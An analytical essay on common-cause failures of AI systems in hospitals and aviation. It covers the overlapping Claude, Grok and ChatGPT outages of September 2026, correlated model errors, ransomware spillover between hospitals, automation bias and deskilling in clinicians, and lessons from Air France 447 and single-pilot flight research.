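Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' status pages, as reported by ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
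|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok failures are plausibly linked. They began within about ten minutes of each other, and Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

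Anthropic has not confirmed the link. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that Anthropic named no outside provider. Anthropic also runs its models on other companies' computers. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which could mean that Anthropic moved work elsewhere or that the two problems were separate.

A fault in Memphis would not explain ChatGPT's outage, which began 80 minutes after Claude's trouble and which OpenAI attributed to a routing error of its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has published evidence for it. If it did happen, a hospital with a second supplier could still lose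 both, even if the two share no equipment, because the first supplier's customers could overload the second when they all switch to it.

Customers can also depend on these models without dealing with the companies that make them. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had problems that morning too and blamed them on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. A hospital's record summariser could likewise rely on one of these models while carrying its own brand name.

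Outage counts help show how surprising the overlap was. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reported six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two. The counts are based on user complaints rather than measured downtime, and a service that normally draws few complaints passes the tenfold mark more easily, so the gap between Claude and ChatGPT may be exaggerated.

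At those rates, Claude and ChatGPT would have problems on the same day three or four times a year by chance (39/90 × 2/90 × 365). Problems within the same few hours would be rarer, but their overlap in September is still weak evidence of a common cause. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for the overlap between Claude and Grok. Memphis is the most likely cause, although neither company has published enough to confirm it.

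### Tracing what two products share

After the CrowdStrike failure, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) advised hospitals to identify the outside technology that their life-critical services need. Besides each product's name, a hospital needs to find out which model the product uses, where that model runs, how the data get there and what else has to work before staff can see the answer.

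Suppose a hospital buys stroke detectors from two companies so that one can cover for the other. The inventory might look like this:

| Layer | Detector A | Detector B | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Company A's own | Company B's own | No |
| Training data | A public scan collection and A's client hospitals | The same public collection and B's client hospitals | Partly |
| Cloud company | X | X | Yes |
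| Data centre | X's eastern site | X's western site | No |
| Network | The hospital's internet line | The same line | Yes |
| Login | The hospital's sign-in service | The same service | Yes |
| Security software | One program on every workstation | The same program | Yes |

The hospital has paid for two detectors, but a cut cable or a bad security update would still disable both. It could cheaply remove some of this risk, for example with a second internet line or a few workstations that run different security software. Macs and Linux computers kept working on 19 July 2024 because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

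Questionnaires will miss some dependencies, since a supplier may not know what its own suppliers use. Engineers can find more by disconnecting one component at a time in a test copy of the system and recording which products stop working. The inventory also goes out of date. A hospital that traced the dependencies of a Claude-based product in April 2026 would have found no connection with the data centre that Anthropic began renting in May.

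Backups can share a fault with the system they protect. In January 2023 the FAA halted US departures for about 90 minutes after the conventional system that sends pilots notices about hazards failed. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. A backup that continually copies the main system protects against hardware failure, but it may also copy errors from that system.

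Testers cannot disconnect training data, so this layer needs a different kind of test. Two companies' models trained on the same scans could have the same blind spot even if the companies share no computers. Models that share an internal component, such as the image tokenizers that Loughzali and colleagues attacked, could also have a blind spot in common.

### The arithmetic of two suppliers

Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.01% of the year (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes.

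Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share. That shared cause takes both down for 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. Their other downtime, 0.9% each, still overlaps by chance (0.009 × 0.009), which adds 43 minutes. The total is about 9.5 hours, eleven times the figure for independent suppliers.

Reliability engineers use β for the fraction of a supplier's downtime caused by faults it shares with the other suppliers. If each of two suppliers is down for a fraction p of the time, both are down at once for a fraction βp + ((1 − β)p)² of the time. With a third supplier, the exponent becomes three, assuming that a shared fault takes down all three.

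| Share of downtime in common | Both of two suppliers down, per year | All of three suppliers down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours | 88 hours |

If suppliers have a tenth of their downtime in common, adding a third saves a hospital only about 43 minutes of downtime a year, while halving the shared downtime would save more than four hours. A hospital with two suppliers should therefore look for what they have in common before it pays for a third.

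A regulator can't see this problem in averages either. If software at each of fifty hospitals is down 1% of the time, average availability is 99% whether the hospitals lose it separately or together. If the failures are independent, five or more hospitals are without the software at the same time for little more than an hour a year, but if the failures all come from one shared server, all fifty are without it for 88 hours a year.

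It is hard to know β in advance. Rare shared failures may not appear in several years of records, and then one bad day can account for most of the total. An estimate based on a quiet period will be too low, so it is more useful to calculate how large β could be before the fallback became inadequate.

### When different models make the same mistake

The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of cancers, and a radiologist looks again whenever either one raises a flag. If their misses are independent, only 1% of cancers get past both. If the second detector also misses half the cancers that the first one misses, 5% get past both, and the second detector catches half of the first one's misses instead of nine-tenths.

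Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were growing more alike as the models improved.

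This weakens the case for using one model to check another. A hospital might ask two models to choose a diagnosis from a list and call a doctor if they disagree. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases, both are wrong on 5%, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those shared errors, then 3% of all cases pass with a wrong diagnosis and no warning. If the errors were independent and the wrong answers random, it would be about 0.3%. The check works even less well for detectors that answer only yes or no, because two wrong answers always match.

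These measurements come from general question sets and from older models that have since been replaced, so a hospital should not assume that the 60% figure applies to its own systems. There is less evidence from medicine. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied groups of deployed models in 2023 and found that some people got a wrong result from every model available. In photographs of skin disease, they found racial disparities in these shared failures that did not appear in the human predictions. If every clinic relied on AI, a patient whom all the models misdiagnosed could seek several opinions and gain nothing from them.

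A hospital can run two detectors on its own stored scans and count the cancers that both miss. If each detector misses 20 of 200 known cancers and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have ten in common, the second detector is a much poorer check than its sensitivity suggests. The hospital should also look at what those ten patients have in common, since a particular scanner or type of tumour may need a human reader every time.

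Aviation has few machine-learned components to compare, but the problem could appear in traffic planning. If an airline and the FAA both relied on Air Space Intelligence's forecasts, their agreement about tomorrow's congestion would be weak evidence that the forecast was right. An airline that also made its own forecast, even a crude one, could check the shared forecast against it.

### How harm spreads to neighbouring hospitals

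When a hospital loses its computers, some of its patients go elsewhere. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego health system whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The attack disabled its electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) measured what happened at two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally.

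| Measure at the two unaffected departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Patients with suspected strokes did not wait noticeably longer for a brain scan, so the departments seem to have protected their most urgent cases. Other patients did worse, with more than twice as many people leaving before a clinician had seen them.

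The study has no comparison group, and some of the increase may have had other causes. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in daily patients persisted after the attacked hospitals recovered, which could reflect the season or the state of the pandemic. Ambulance arrivals fell back much further, so they are better evidence of spillover. The study also lacks data from the region's two other large health systems, where more of the diverted patients may have gone.

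In one study of hospitals near a ransomware target, the share of patients who survived cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes this finding in a review of 59 studies. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the study probably included few patients, and the true effect could be much smaller. A decline is still plausible, because staff in a crowded emergency department have less time for each patient, and cardiac arrest needs very fast treatment.

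Larger studies in the same review also suggest that people die as a result of these attacks. One estimated that inpatient deaths at attacked US hospitals rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down, which would mean 69 to 76 extra deaths between 2016 and 2021 among patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. But Dameff and colleagues cite a study of the 2017 WannaCry attack on English hospitals that detected no change in mortality. Security staff stopped that attack within a day, so a short outage may do far less harm than one that lasts for weeks.

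All these hospitals lost much more than AI. A hospital that lost only its stroke detector would still have a scanner and doctors, so neighbouring hospitals would be less affected. But in the spillover studies most of the region's hospitals were still working, which might not be true in a shared AI failure. If a fraction f of a region's capacity stops, the patient load on the rest rises by a fraction f/(1 − f). They must treat a third more patients when a quarter of capacity stops, and twice as many when half stops. In May 2021 another ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers nationwide, so a hospital had few unaffected public hospitals to send patients to.

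Straw and colleagues cite a finding that attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times further from the nearest unattacked hospital than attacked urban hospitals were. A regional plan should therefore show which neighbouring hospitals use the same systems, because the closest one may be unable to help.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with no slack in which to stop it. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts that interact.

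The CrowdStrike failure fits this description. A program meant to protect computers disabled them, and the fault spread around the world before most customers were awake. It affected industries that have almost no connection to each other except the software they buy.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, but serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training, backups, attention to small faults, and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

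Perrow's theory is hard to disprove because almost any accident looks complex and tightly coupled afterwards. The Berkeley group based high-reliability theory on organisations that had done well, some of which may just have been lucky so far. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected high-reliability theory to do better, but he found a series of near misses that gave more support to Perrow.

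For shared AI, the more important difference is who controls the system. An airline or a hospital can train its own staff and investigate its own mistakes, and commercial aviation's safety record suggests that this works. But a hospital can't prevent errors in a supplier's update that it never sees. Delta could have had better crew-tracking software, but it couldn't have corrected the supplier's rule with 21 fields.

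Perrow is too pessimistic here, though, because CrowdStrike's own analysis lists ordinary mistakes with ordinary remedies. The most useful remedy would have been a staged release. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, and engineers had waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging a release loosens the coupling, in Perrow's sense, and works even if no one predicts the next mistake.

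Staged releases leave the last customers unprotected against new attacks for longer. Diagnostic AI rarely needs such urgent updates, so there is little reason to install a new version everywhere on the same day. The harder problem is that a model can lose sensitivity without crashing, so a supplier could install a faulty version at five hospitals, hear no complaints for a month and then send it to five hundred. Unless the first hospitals test the new version on stored scans with known diagnoses, staging the release only delays the failure.

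### What a second supplier costs

Using different suppliers may reduce common-cause failures, but it adds expense and work. Each product needs its own contract, its own connection to the records system and its own tests after every update. Staff have to learn two ways of working, which creates new chances for error. Patients treated with the second-best product may also get worse care every day in exchange for protection that is needed only occasionally.

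Suppose a country scans ten million people a year and 1% are sick. The best detector has a sensitivity of 90% and its rival 88%. If half the hospitals have to use the rival, they miss 1,000 more cases every year.

Suppose also that each product has a silent failure once in ten years, which lowers its sensitivity by five percentage points for three months. If every hospital uses one product, a failure causes 1,250 missed cases, or 125 a year on average. If the market is split equally between two products, each failure causes 625 missed cases, but there are twice as many failures, so the average is still 125 a year. Diversity makes the worst event smaller but doesn't reduce the average harm from failures, and on these figures it adds 1,000 missed cases a year.

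Splitting a region between suppliers makes more sense if harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. This can happen in a visible outage, when hospitals run out of neighbours that can help. If the two products were equally good, splitting the region also wouldn't lead to more missed cases. The case for splitting is therefore good for urgent work such as stroke alerts, but much weaker for screening.

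A second product could do more good if the hospital ran it on only a sample of scans. The hospital could use the best detector for every scan and run the other on one scan in twenty, without showing the second product's answers to the radiologists. If the two started to disagree more often, the hospital would investigate, and a silent failure that might have lasted three months could end after a few weeks. This costs far less than two complete systems, and patients still get the better detector. It would miss a fault that both products share, so radiologists also need to read some scans without any AI.

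## Keeping clinicians and pilots able to catch errors and take over

When every AI product a hospital uses shares the same fault, a person is the only check left. Suppliers and regulators often rely on that person and call this keeping a human in the loop. The person must be able both to notice that the AI is wrong and to do the task well enough without it. If a radiologist notices half of the software's errors and gives the right diagnosis in 80% of those cases, she corrects only 40% of them overall.

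### Noticing wrong advice on scans

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would catch wrong advice about mammograms. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

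| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the drop exaggerates the likely harm to patients. The researchers counted any wrong category as an error, even when a reader confused the two most suspicious categories, which usually lead to a biopsy either way. They also compared wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help.

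A smaller experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked bulging arteries that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19.

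Experience helps, but even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms on which the AI gave bad advice. A hospital that relies on junior staff to check its software should expect them to catch fewer errors than the senior staff who tested it.

However, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from AI instead of a colleague. People may be more sceptical of software than of each other. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

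The experiments also contain far more AI errors than a good product makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer that made them less accurate. That rate is low, but a department with 500 cases a day would see about one such error daily. Rare errors may also be harder to catch over months of routine work than in a short trial, because staff have less reason to expect them.

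### Noticing wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis, so researchers have tested whether training helps doctors resist such arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using these models and checking their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. About 70% of the doctors consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

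Half of the doctors received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The course therefore did not fully protect doctors from the errors. Since all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also had no group working without AI.

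Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having doctors answer first. Each of 46 doctors, mostly experienced dermatologists, answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw the answer from a language model that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

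The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and the model wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

Doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support. Hospitals often ask for citations so that staff can check an answer, but a citation that looks relevant can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some doctors may have found the answer convincing first and then judged its sources generously.

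Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In the same study, they kept a wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases where the model was right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4, an older model, and saw almost no improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors scored 76% with access and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Telling staff to distrust the AI would therefore reduce errors from following bad advice but increase errors from ignoring good advice, so staff need a way to tell which answers to distrust.

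### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of an acquired skill because a machine now does the task. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI detectors in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the detectors were introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

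The study covered 1,443 procedures done without AI assistance. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

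This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. After the change, the centres chose by date whether to use AI, but Zhou points out that it is unclear from the paper whether every later patient was randomly assigned to go without it. The share of women also fell, from 62% of the earlier group to 55% of the later one. That should have raised detection, because men in the study had more adenomas, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

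The researchers did not report withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Doctors who hurry find less, so if they worked faster on days without AI, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This could have been due to chance, but the drop of about a fifth is similar to that in the main measure, so it is hardly evidence against deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas is more reassuring because it held steady, at 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after, although these growths are too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

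The results with AI are puzzling too, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of assisted procedures, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI, according to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The difference could be due to chance. If not, either the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would weaken the case for deskilling, or the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for.

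Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, concludes that earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy would have made it look better than it was if the doctors in them had got worse at working unaided. In the Polish figures, for example, AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points compared with unassisted procedures from the same months, but to subtract 3.1 compared with those from the months before. The large Veterans study is less prone to this problem because it compared facilities that had detectors with others that didn't.

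A change in attention seems a more plausible explanation than lost skill, since doctors with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, and they may carry that habit into procedures without AI. The Polish researchers similarly suggest that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the loss might be quick to reverse, but patients would be just as badly off in the meantime.

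### Studies that found no decline

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and followed the doctors from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. But doctors can improve over three years anyway, which could hide a decline caused by the AI.

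A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. This explanation seems at least as likely, because an invasive cancer is usually much easier to see than the small growths that the AI helps to find.

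*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that is the closest thing to a replication. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The main measure was the share of procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the trial's percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

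| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial was too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose any skill.

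The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that abandons its AI, but it would help much less in an outage, because on the first morning the doctors would be in the position of the Polish group, with patient lists already full.

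So deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven, and any loss may be short-lived. The evidence for skill loss is better after much longer periods without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used conventional automation software for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

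### Skills that nobody learns

A doctor who has lost a skill can probably recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned it. Studies that compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI cannot detect this, because these trainees have never worked without it.

The clearest experiment comes from programming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant, Lenharo reports. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The experiment used a single short task, so it can't show how much people would learn over several years of training.

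In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but most of that gain may have come from the AI rather than from their own skill. Once the researchers took it away and adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors did no better or worse than at the start, about 17 months earlier. Some did very few procedures in the last phase, in one case only 14, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in either direction.

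A department can rely for years on staff who trained before AI arrived, and its results without AI will look fine until those staff retire. It should therefore report new staff's unaided performance separately from that of their older colleagues.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some skills are worth losing. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young doctors trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, many of those complications can be handled without open surgery.

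The argument is sound when something other than the old skill can deal with the new technology's failures. In Chehade's example, better keyhole methods replaced open surgery as the way to deal with them. But surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation, so at least some of them must keep the skill.

People need to keep an old skill when it is the fallback, or when they use it to judge the machine's output. Reading a mammogram unaided meets both conditions. The LungIMPACT trial suggests that little would happen if hospitals stopped sorting chest X-rays by urgency, so a hospital could let staff forget how to do that, but they would still need to know how to read the X-rays.

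### The ironies of automation

Aviation and heavy industry faced these problems long before machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about factories and power plants run by conventional automation, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge begins by arguing that when designers consider people unreliable, they automate as much as they can. This leaves operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

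Operators lose manual skill when they do not use it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which usually takes more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency does not have that time.

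People also find it hard to monitor the machine. Experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. And if designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

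She also observed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors will not have. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers are likely to find that hard to accept, since a system that rarely fails looks like the best place to save money.

Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A machine-learning component often fails without an obvious sign, so a doctor checking one has a harder task than most of the operators she described.

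### Air France 447

An obvious failure can still end badly. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot, which was conventional software, disconnected as designed, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

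The crew knew at once that the autopilot was off. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

In its final report in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. The aircraft also gave them confusing signals. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer treated it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the speed became valid and the warning came back.

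The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the disconnection and returned about a minute and a half after it. Despite his experience and short absence, he could not work out what was happening in time. This matches Bainbridge's point that a person who takes over needs time to understand the situation as well as the skill to control it.

### Practising manual flight

In 2013 the FAA warned airlines that constant use of automated systems does not reinforce pilots' manual skills, and encouraged them to promote hand flying when conditions allow. EASA gave similar advice the same year. In 2022 the FAA issued broader guidance, asking airlines to train pilots in manual flying and let them practise it on normal flights. These documents are recommendations, so the amount of practice depends on the airline.

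Hand flying in good weather and light traffic keeps up the skills for an ordinary approach. It would not have prepared the Air France crew, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot at altitudes where they may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Pilots can safely practise a high-altitude stall only in a simulator.

Automation may weaken pilots' ability to think through a flight more than their ability to handle the controls. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, even though most of them rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. An airline whose pilots practise only hand-flown landings could therefore miss the more serious decline in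 these other skills.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. EASA funded research into this idea and into flying whole trips with a single pilot. Dutch and German aerospace researchers studied both through a survey, interviews and simulator experiments.

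*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) reports simulator results on flying with a single pilot in cruise. A planned return to two pilots caused no particular problems. When an emergency cut short the other pilot's rest, crews had difficulty working as a team again, partly because that pilot had just woken up and had been out of touch with the flight for so long.

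People are slower and less alert just after waking. The experiments did not show that this harmed the crews' performance, but few people took part. Earlier studies suggest the effect can last up to 35 minutes. Under current guidance, a pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and should then wait 20 minutes before taking control. The proposed rest would last two hours or more. Most pilots in the experiments found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period. Some considered it unrealistic in an emergency, especially for a captain, and the Air France emergency lasted less than five minutes.

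AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the researchers concluded that with current cockpits, "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot flight "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a crew change, so they could not assess how much those systems would help. The conclusion does not show that single-pilot operation is unsafe, but those who want to remove a pilot should have to prove that it is as safe as flying with two.

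EASA has paused its work on rules for single-pilot flights. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. The second pilot now does all of this and also checks the first pilot's decisions.

### Comparing the remedies

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Some proposed remedies have much more evidence than others, and some work better for noticing errors than for preserving skill.

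**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** is the safeguard with the most trial evidence, and the results are mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional decision first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

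*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 doctors diagnosed written cases better when they judged first or when they first saw the opinion of a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 82% when they judged first, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 75% without AI. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial favoured doctors who followed it.

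In the same study, the doctors' answers also influenced the AI. When it received the doctor's answer along with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. Judging first is therefore weak protection against persuasive advice. A better reason for it is that doctors practise on every case, and the hospital can see from each first answer how well they work alone.

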